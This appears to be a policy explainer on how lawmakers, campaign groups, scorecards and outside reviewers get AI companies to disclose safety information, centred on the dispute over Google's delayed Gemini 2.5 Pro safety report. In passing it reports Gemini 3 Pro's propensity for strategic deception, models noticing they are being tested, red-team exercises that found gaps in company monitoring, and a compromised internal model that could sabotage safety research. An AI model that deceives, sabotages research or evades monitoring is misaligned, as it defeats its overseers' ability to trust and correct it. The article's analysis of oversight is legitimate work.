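# How politicians and public pressure get AI companies to disclose their safety measures

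## What AI companies can disclose and who can make them do it

AI safety disclosure means that companies that build or sell AI systems share information about the dangers of those systems and what the companies do to contain them. They can share it with the public, with a government in confidence, or with an outside evaluator who agrees to keep parts of it secret. Most of the debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A model's developer is the company that trains it, and its deployer is the company that offers it to users, though these are often the same company.

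Until 2025, disclosure depended mostly on voluntary public commitments that no law enforced. California, New York and the European Union have since made some disclosures compulsory. Politicians and campaigners still have to ask companies for anything those laws don't cover.

### Why outsiders depend on the companies

Anyone with an account can question a released chatbot and record what it does wrong, but they cannot see how the model behaved before the developer added safeguards or which tests it failed during development. Some models are never released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) examines the models that developers use internally to write code, generate training data, evaluate other models and do AI research. A faulty or compromised model used this way could tamper with safety research or poison its successor's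 training data, and outsiders cannot test for this unless the developer gives them access.

Charnock and colleagues concede that a company's report on such models is hard to verify, since a developer could understate the danger without anyone outside catching it. They still think the incentive to mislead is weak, because regulators can later hold published statements against the company. That is probably too hopeful, because regulators would need contrary evidence to do so, and the company holds that evidence.

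AI companies have reasons to withhold safety information even when their results are good. A score on a hard programming test can show competitors how advanced a developer's model is, and a detailed account of a monitoring system can help people evade it. Disclosure can also add to a company's legal risk, since a plaintiff could use an internal memo about a known danger as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to clear standards and independent parties check it. It also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers, the current or former employees who report wrongdoing or danger.

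### The four kinds of document

A **model card**, or system card, is published with a model and describes its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019, but the contents vary widely between companies. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses and how well it resists attack, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, which covered test attacks by several outside organisations. Across 100 model cards, the technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while the safety-critical ones often appeared less than half the time. A reader can check whether a card was published on the day of release and which tests it lists, and can rerun the public benchmarks on the released model. The reader has to trust the company's account of private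 tests and of tests on a version without safeguards.

A **safety framework** is a company's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. The evaluation nonprofit METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. They typically call for tests during training and both before and after deployment. Outsiders can hold a company to its framework if the promises are specific enough to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared what companies had promised to publish. OpenAI had committed to releasing the scope of its testing and its reasons for deploying a model, so outsiders could tell if it broke that promise. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had listed the abilities it tracks but had not committed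 to publishing system cards or risk assessments.

In a **risk report**, a company argues how dangerous its models are and how far its safeguards reduce the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is a full-length example. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) describes how harm could happen and defends eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It then lists reasons the argument might fail, for instance that models may notice they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. The report also covers unreleased models, which makes it more informative than a model card but harder to check. Readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but most of the evidence needed to verify the claims themselves is inside the company.

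In an **incident report**, a company tells a government or the public about something that went wrong. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Incident reports are the disclosures outsiders can check best when somebody outside the company is harmed, because the victim usually has logs or memories to compare with the company's account. If a model misbehaves inside the company and harms nobody else, there may be no second account.

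### Who gets to read it, and whether it proves anything

A law can require companies to disclose some information to the public and other information to a regulator. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety framework and file quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act makes such summaries confidential. Confidentiality is useful because it lets a regulator ask for details that no company would publish. But the public has to trust the regulator to understand the filing and act on it, and researchers who might have spotted an error never see it.

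A company can also describe a safeguard truthfully without showing that it works. If a developer states that it monitors its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) for misbehaviour, evidence that the monitoring works would be the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour it catches, or the results when a skilled person tries to beat it. METR's *Updates* page lists two such attempts. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, published in October 2026, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found several. Despite these vulnerabilities, both companies could have accurately stated in a model card that they had monitoring.

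A company can also disclose evidence that is too weak to support its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. Anthropic had based this rating in part on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the rating because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would likely have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

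### The levers, from publicity to law

The table runs roughly from the weakest legal force to the strongest. Details differ by country, and the middle rows overlap.

| Lever | Who holds it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Press and campaign pressure | Journalists, campaign groups, employees who speak out | Bad publicity |
| Scorecards | Research and advocacy groups that grade companies | A low grade beside competitors' grades |
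| Letters of inquiry | Any legislator, alone or with others | No legal penalty; the legislator can publicise the silence |
| Ministerial summons | A government minister | Usually no direct penalty; the minister can threaten new rules |
| Hearings | A legislative committee, usually through its chair | An empty chair, or a subpoena if the committee will issue one |
| Subpoenas | In Congress, committees and often their chairs | Possible prosecution for contempt, or a court ruling that the recipient must comply |
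| Regulators' information orders | An agency with that power in its statute | A court order or a fine, depending on the statute |
| Lawsuits | Injured people, public prosecutors, other parties with a claim | A judge can order the company to produce documents and penalise it if it does not |
| Disclosure statutes | A legislature writes them; a regulator or prosecutor enforces them | The penalties in the statute, even if nobody had asked for the document |

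The important break in the table comes at the subpoena. A company may lawfully ignore a letter of inquiry, even one with numbered questions, a deadline and thirty signatures, but it can face a legal penalty if it does not answer a subpoena, order or notice. A company may also decline an invitation to a hearing, though an invitation looks more formal than a letter. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, announced a session for October. One of the proposed questions was whether safety testing before release should be legally mandatory. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

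One advantage of a statute is that it can require a document before anyone suspects a problem. Somebody who writes a letter or drafts a subpoena has to know roughly what to ask for, and often they know only because an incident has already become public. A lawsuit may uncover much more than a statute, including emails and internal memos, but only on the matters in dispute, and the judge may seal what is found.

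### Why a minority member of Congress can only write

Much of the pressure on AI companies in the United States has come from legislators whose party does not control their chamber, which limits what they can do. The Supreme Court has held that the power to investigate is implied in the power to legislate, and it belongs to the House and the Senate as bodies. Each chamber delegates this power to its committees, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), and a committee has only the powers its chamber has given it. Individual members have no power of their own to compel companies to disclose information.

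Almost all House committees let their chair, who comes from the majority party, issue subpoenas. Most Senate committees require the chair to get the consent of the ranking member, the senior member from the minority, so a minority senator can block some subpoenas but cannot initiate one. Ranking members and ordinary members also cannot open an official hearing or investigation. During a hearing, the minority has a limited right to call witnesses, and each member of a House committee gets up to five minutes to question every witness.

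Any member of Congress can still ask anyone to cooperate voluntarily. This is why, in August 2026, House Democrats who wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath had to address their letter to the Republican Speaker, as *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes. They also wrote to the companies directly, but the deadline they set had no legal force.

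A congressional subpoena must concern a matter within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose, and recipients keep their constitutional rights. If a recipient refuses to comply, Congress has to seek a criminal prosecution or ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

### The case for withholding, and the replies

Some of the reasons companies give for secrecy are good. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The misuse argument is much stronger for specifics than for general facts. A test report on biological weapons can show readers which methods work, and an exact description of a monitor can show an attacker, or a misaligned model, what the monitor misses. Charnock and colleagues distinguish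 between the methods a developer uses to shape a model's behaviour, which rarely expose a particular weakness when disclosed, and the safeguards that catch violations, which can. For safeguards, they suggest publishing a redacted or high-level version and sending the full document to a regulator or a trusted evaluator through secure channels.

Objections to disclosure based on competition are harder to answer, because in AI they are partly about safety. If one developer reveals that it has moved a large share of its computing power to internal research, others may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries instead of raw figures, and giving some facts to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. Both measures would help with figures that lose their value in a few months, but would do little to protect a research method that stays valuable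 for years.

Companies facing a lawsuit have another reason to keep quiet, because the other side can use anything they publish against them. This is a fair reason to be careful about the facts in dispute, but not to withhold a safety framework or tests of an unrelated model. A court can also order a company to give documents to the other side under terms that keep them confidential.

Companies are least likely to cite embarrassment as a reason for withholding information. Charnock and colleagues admit that no redaction scheme removes the risk of embarrassment, because a regulator who reads the full version may still dislike what is there. They also relay the worry that a company that must publish whatever it finds may look less hard for problems, which deserves more attention than it gets. Confidential review eases that worry but leaves the public with less information.

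Confidential review by an evaluator also depends on the company's goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR disclosed that any of the four could have left partway through without the public hearing of it. It also said that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement calls. A regulator with a statutory power to demand documents does not depend on the company's goodwill for access.

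Companies can also redact the most important evidence from a report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR was free to disclose that these redactions had been made, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than undisclosed redaction, but they cannot judge the missing evidence for themselves.

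Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) granted that there was a case for not publishing such material, but said this was no reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

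## British lawmakers and the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

British politicians had been asking AI companies for safety documents for three years before Byrne wrote to Anthropic. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies ahead of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, the week before the summit, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request had no legal force, but it was easy to meet because the companies could write the documents themselves, and the summit gave them a deadline and an audience.

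Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let a new government body, the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not yet given it pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### What Google signed in Seoul

The next summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, though some news reports on the later dispute date it to February. The hosts, Britain and South Korea, announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, said the commitments would help establish best practices among leading developers.

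The commitments are voluntary. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs, and the dispute over Gemini turned on four passages:

- In the introduction, companies promise to publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
- Under paragraph I, they assess a model's risks before deploying it. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or their home governments.
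- Under paragraph VII, they are open with the public about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the details they hold back with trusted parties, including their home governments.
- Under paragraph VIII, they explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models.

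These terms required companies to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France, but set no deadline for a report on any particular model. A "home government" is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, even though DeepMind is based in London. Paragraph VIII is stricter, because a company could satisfy it by admitting that no outsiders took part, but not by staying silent.

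*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes a similar, earlier promise that Google made at the White House in July 2023. Google pledged to publish a report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Because this pledge concerned individual releases, it fits a complaint about a missing report better than anything in the Seoul text. But the British campaign against Google relied mainly on the Seoul commitments, which the British government had helped to negotiate.

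### From the release to the fuller model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. It said the model beat rivals on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google called this version "experimental", but within days it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, TIME later reported.

Journalists were the first to press Google about the missing report. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because it was an experimental release. She said Google wanted to collect feedback from a limited release first and would publish a model card when the model went into production. Fortune also asked whether the British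 or American government AI institutes had tested the model. Google did not answer, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was eight pages long including the cover, and most of it described the model and its benchmark scores. The only safety figures were five automated scores comparing the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text prompts, for instance, the newer model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often. Google said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results and did not mention outside testers.

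Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have decided to hold back results until every user had the model. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It was now calling the model a "preview", and said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, when the final version was generally available.

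On 28 April Google replaced the card with a much better 17-page version. A revision dated 9 May, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), gives results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, hacking, AI research and the ability to deceive overseers. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. But it had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google was preparing a response that included more frequent testing. Safety reports are meant to convey findings like this, but Google published this one more than a month after it released the model to the public.

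In the fuller card, Google also rescored the same March model. Its improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro shrank from 4.2 percentage points to 0.8 on image prompts and grew from 3.6 to 7 on text prompts. Google explained that it had refined its tests and that the figures were not comparable with those in earlier cards. That is reasonable, but nobody outside the company could tell which set of figures was more accurate.

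Google also became less clear about when it had tested for dangerous capabilities. In the April card, it listed these tests among evaluations held "prior to release". In the May version, it dropped those words and wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. The two cards do not show whether Google finished testing 2.5 Pro before releasing it, though it may well have.

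Google now acknowledged "third party external testers" but did not name them. It said outsiders had run tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that it would report only its own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a scorecard on AI companies, found half a page on external evaluations in the 17-page card. Google published a longer technical report in late June. According to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google did not name the outside testers, or say whether any government was among them, in any of the later reports.

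### How PauseAI recruited the parliamentarians

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers can make advanced systems safe. On 30 June 2025 it held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Its demands there were far more modest than a moratorium. In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group asked Google to do three things:

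1. Define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use.
2. Publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each release which government agencies and independent testers are involved, and when they do their testing.

PauseAI UK then put the same demands in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Volunteers emailed their MPs and asked them to sign. After showing the letter to TIME, the group published it as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) on 29 August with the names of 60 parliamentarians. The signatories included Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

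The list of "parliamentarians" who signed the letter has since grown to 63. Fourteen are members of the House of Commons, and the others sit in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories came from more than ten parties, which made it hard to dismiss the letter as partisan, but they had no power to make Google answer it. Signing was also easy and committed them to nothing further.

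Other companies were also late to publish safety reports. OpenAI took 22 days to publish the one for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, and by the end of August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary at the time, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. The government then reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI. With no British law to invoke, the signatories had to rely on Google's voluntary promises.

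### Which promises Google broke

The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI argued more carefully in its background document that Google had broken the spirit of paragraph I and explicitly violated paragraph VIII, a claim that is easier to defend.

The Seoul text does not define deployment, so Google had some room to argue that its promises applied only to a finished product and not to a model it called "experimental". But it had offered the model to hundreds of millions of people. The signatories were right to reject this defence, because a company that could postpone its obligations by choosing a label would have hardly any. Doshi's account of a limited release followed by a production launch might have been fair for a small trial, but not for a release of this size.

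PauseAI UK complained that no safety report accompanied the release. Google had promised public transparency without saying when it would provide it, so the delay did not clearly break the promise as worded. It did defeat much of the promise's purpose, since people were using the model for weeks before they could read about its risks. The signatories overstated this part of their case by writing that only a "minimal" model card had appeared a month after the release. The minimal card came after three weeks, and the one that followed at about a month had pages of test results.

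Under paragraph I, Google had to assess the risks before deployment, and it consistently maintained that it had. Nobody outside the company has shown otherwise, although the changes to the model card are a reason for doubt. The same paragraph leaves outside evaluation to the company's judgement through the words "as appropriate", so Google could release a model without outside tests and still claim to have kept the promise.

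Google's clearest breach was its failure to explain the role of outsiders. Its first card did not mention outside testers, and when Google did mention them, it did not say whether a government was involved. It had also not answered reporters who asked about this directly. Google's best defence would be that paragraph VIII calls for a general account of how the company works with outsiders, not a list of testers for each model. The wording allows that reading and does not require names. But a bare reference to external testers explains little about how they take part, and for five months the public could not learn whether any government had examined Google's most capable model.

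Google rejected these criticisms. Its spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and stood by its testing and reporting (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The spokesperson added that Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous safety checks "as part of our development process", some of them by UK AISI.

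### What Google told TIME

Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release on 25 March, though most readers would take the statement above to mean that AISI had tested the model before the public could use it. Google also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME did not report how long after the release AISI got access, what it found, or whether the three companies had started earlier.

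A government test that begins after release cannot affect the decision to release, though it can still lead the developer to strengthen the safeguards or change the next model. At Bletchley, the four developers had agreed to testing before release.

Giving AISI late access still did not clearly breach the Seoul commitments, because Britain is not Google's home government and under paragraph I companies only agreed to consider results from outside evaluations where appropriate. The disclosure did more damage to Google's claim that it ran rigorous checks during development than to its claim that it had kept its commitments. It also partly remedied the breach of paragraph VIII, since Google had told a magazine what it had left out of its safety documents.

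### What changed with Gemini 3

Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025 (Tiwary, 2025, *Bringing Gemini 3 to Enterprise*). Pichai's launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, referred readers to a model card. A separate report on dangerous capabilities was also available, and the technology news site The Stack quoted it in its launch coverage. Google again called the model a "preview", but this time it did not use the label as a reason to delay publishing safety information.

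| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First model card | 22 days after release | At release |
| Dangerous-capability results | 34 days after release | At release |
| Names of outside testers | Given to TIME after five months | Some given in the launch announcement |
| UK AISI's access | After release | "Early access", with no date |
| Findings of outside testers | Little detail | Summaries for each area of risk |

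Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave much more information about outside testing. One outside evaluation found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at acting stealthily. Other outside evaluators rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades, and found its answers too incomplete to help an attacker significantly. Another test used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies.

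The report still had gaps. Google referred only to "third party evaluator(s)" and didn't say who had done which test. It named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode only in the launch announcement, so readers could not match a finding to the organisation behind it or ask that organisation whether Google had summarised it fairly. Google also gave no dates for the tests. It disclosed that the evaluators had tested a "similar earlier version" of the model, and it judged that the final version was not materially more capable. Testing before release often means testing an earlier version, but readers have to trust the company that the difference was small.

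Google partly met PauseAI's demands for this model. It published promptly and named some of its testers, but it did not give the dates of their work. "Early access" for AISI probably means access before release, which would be a real improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google did not say how early it was or what the institute found.

In December Google DeepMind also signed a new research agreement with AISI. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes it as including joint publications and access to the company's models and data. The agreement could bring more of AISI's work into public view, but Isaac and Larter do not say that every new model will go to the institute before release.

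### Whether the letter made the difference

The timing suggests the letter did little to bring about the better reports. Google had said on 2 April that a report was coming, and in the card of 16 April it promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities. It published the fuller card two months before the protest and four months before the letter. By 1 August it had also produced the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for its next major model.

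Google also faced other pressure over the same months. Journalists and policy experts had criticised it since April, and the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July. Google did not mention the letter in the Gemini 3 announcement or in its account of the AISI agreement. The letter may have helped staff who already wanted prompt reports to argue for them, or made another late report look more embarrassing, but there is no public evidence of either.

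There is better evidence that the letter helped bring out the facts about AISI's access. Google had not answered this question in April or addressed it in its later reports. It answered when TIME was preparing an article about 60 parliamentarians accusing it of breaking its word. The journalist's question directly prompted the answer, and the letter gave TIME a reason to ask and Google a reason to reply.

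Google has kept its discretion over outside testing. The company still commits to involving external parties only "where required or appropriate", according to Google DeepMind's web page on its safety framework, which lists a version dated 17 April 2026.

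## Scorecards and outside reviews of company safety reports

While PauseAI UK pressed one company about one model, several research and advocacy groups grade many AI companies at once, so readers can see when a company hasn't published something its competitors have. The graders choose a list of indicators, collect each company's documents and score them. They usually let each company comment, so it can correct an error or publish something it had left out. Then they release the ranking, and journalists tend to lead with the companies at the bottom. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), for example, leads with Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, which got some of the worst grades in a December 2025 index.

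Scorecards can include even companies that would ignore a letter, because graders can work from public documents. For the latest edition of Stanford University's index, the team asked 23 companies to take part. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the team wrote reports on six others.

### Three scorecards

Stanford's index measures openness in general, including openness about safety. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to encourage developers to share more and to track whether they did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) groups its 100 indicators into three categories, covering how a developer builds a model, the model's properties, and how people get and use it. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about whether the developer has disclosed something.

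The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Most of the rise came from a change in method. The researchers searched for the information themselves for the first edition, but asked developers to submit reports for the second, and each developer disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. The later fall is harder to interpret because the team rewrote the indicators in early 2025 and graded some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek, so it doesn't mean that a typical company withdrew a third of what it had published. The highest score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 95, for IBM, whose models are well behind the frontier, which shows that a company can be very open about a model that poses little danger.

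The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies specifically on safety. The institute, an advocacy group, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that asked about gaps such as whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the areas, from the institute's summary. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI.

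| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F | F |
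| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F | F |

The top three companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which includes showing a plan for handling existential risks.

The third scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, has the narrowest subject. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, far above the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

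Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Their safeguards against losing control of a model were also very weak, and mostly described research they hoped to do.

### How a company passes or fails

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. The graders looked for a relevant passage in each framework, quoted it, explained how far it met the criterion and suggested an improvement. Anthropic scored 75% because it describes the role of its Responsible Scaling Officer in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it. The other eight companies scored 0%.

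A company could therefore raise its score substantially by adding a page to its framework. Giving an existing manager a new title could raise the score as much as appointing someone with the authority to delay a launch, though the appointment might also make the company's models safer. The researchers list this as a limitation because they check whether a commitment is present, and a documented commitment may not match what the company does.

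### Whether grades change conduct

xAI is a useful test because it was late with a document that its competitors had already published. Under the Seoul commitments, it should have published a safety framework by February 2025. At that point it had only a draft, which it promised to revise within three months. It missed this deadline too, drew criticism from watchdog groups and the press, and published a finished framework in August 2025.

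The criticism may have sped up xAI's framework, but xAI would soon have needed one anyway. A few weeks earlier, it had agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework.

Despite the new document, xAI's grade was a D that December and an F by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found nothing in it that tied crossing a danger threshold to a decision about deployment, so the thresholds were effectively non-binding. They also found no test results on AI research ability and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Stricter grading could explain part of the fall, but the reviewers saw little sign that adopting its first framework had changed how xAI handled risk.

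Good grades have not stopped companies from weakening their promises either. Anthropic had pledged to stop training any model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. Anthropic still kept its C+ and first place.

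GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, offered a reasonable defence of what Anthropic did. It concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice, though it raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse. This is a problem for anyone who grades documents, because a bold promise usually scores better than a modest one, even if the company would break it.

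Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. But the institute noted that American and European legal deadlines were approaching, which may have mattered more to Meta than its grade.

The clearest effect of any scorecard so far came from Stanford's 2024 edition, when developers released new information because the graders asked for it. Scorecards seem to work well at getting companies to release information they already have and don't much mind sharing. There is far less evidence that scorecards get companies to run tests they would have skipped or delay models they wanted to sell.

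### Objections to the graders

Companies with large policy teams can produce better paperwork than small ones, and a reader may mistake a good grade for a safe product. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs. This objection applies most strongly to SaferAI's study, which looks only at frameworks. It applies less to the Future of Life Institute's index, where xAI finished below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud even though those two had not published frameworks. Paperwork still gives outsiders a written promise they can hold the company to.

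The graders also choose what counts. SaferAI handles this well: it published its reasoning for all 780 scores, and readers who dislike its weights can apply different ones. Stanford avoids explicit weights, but a subject with ten questions still counts for more than a subject with two. The Future of Life Institute lets each expert decide how much each indicator matters and keeps the individual grades confidential. Readers can check its evidence but not how an expert used it to reach a grade, which is a real weakness in the best-known of the three scorecards.

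Some graders also advocate AI regulation, and low grades for the industry help their case. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation in early 2026, and one of its seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that lobbies for it. The grades could still be right, and SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first using a different method. But the Institute and SaferAI worry about the same catastrophic risks and read many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the grades are right than it seems.

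### METR's review from inside Anthropic

A more basic limit of scorecards is that graders can't tell whether a company's private evidence supports what it published. Somebody has to see the evidence to check that. METR has done this at Anthropic since at least October 2025, when it read both the redacted and the full drafts of a report on whether Claude models might sabotage the company's work (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now covers how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has revised it four times since February.

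METR's review of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research went much deeper than earlier reviews. It lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and what the staff told it.

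Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets out how uncertain this was:

- METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- The main public evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
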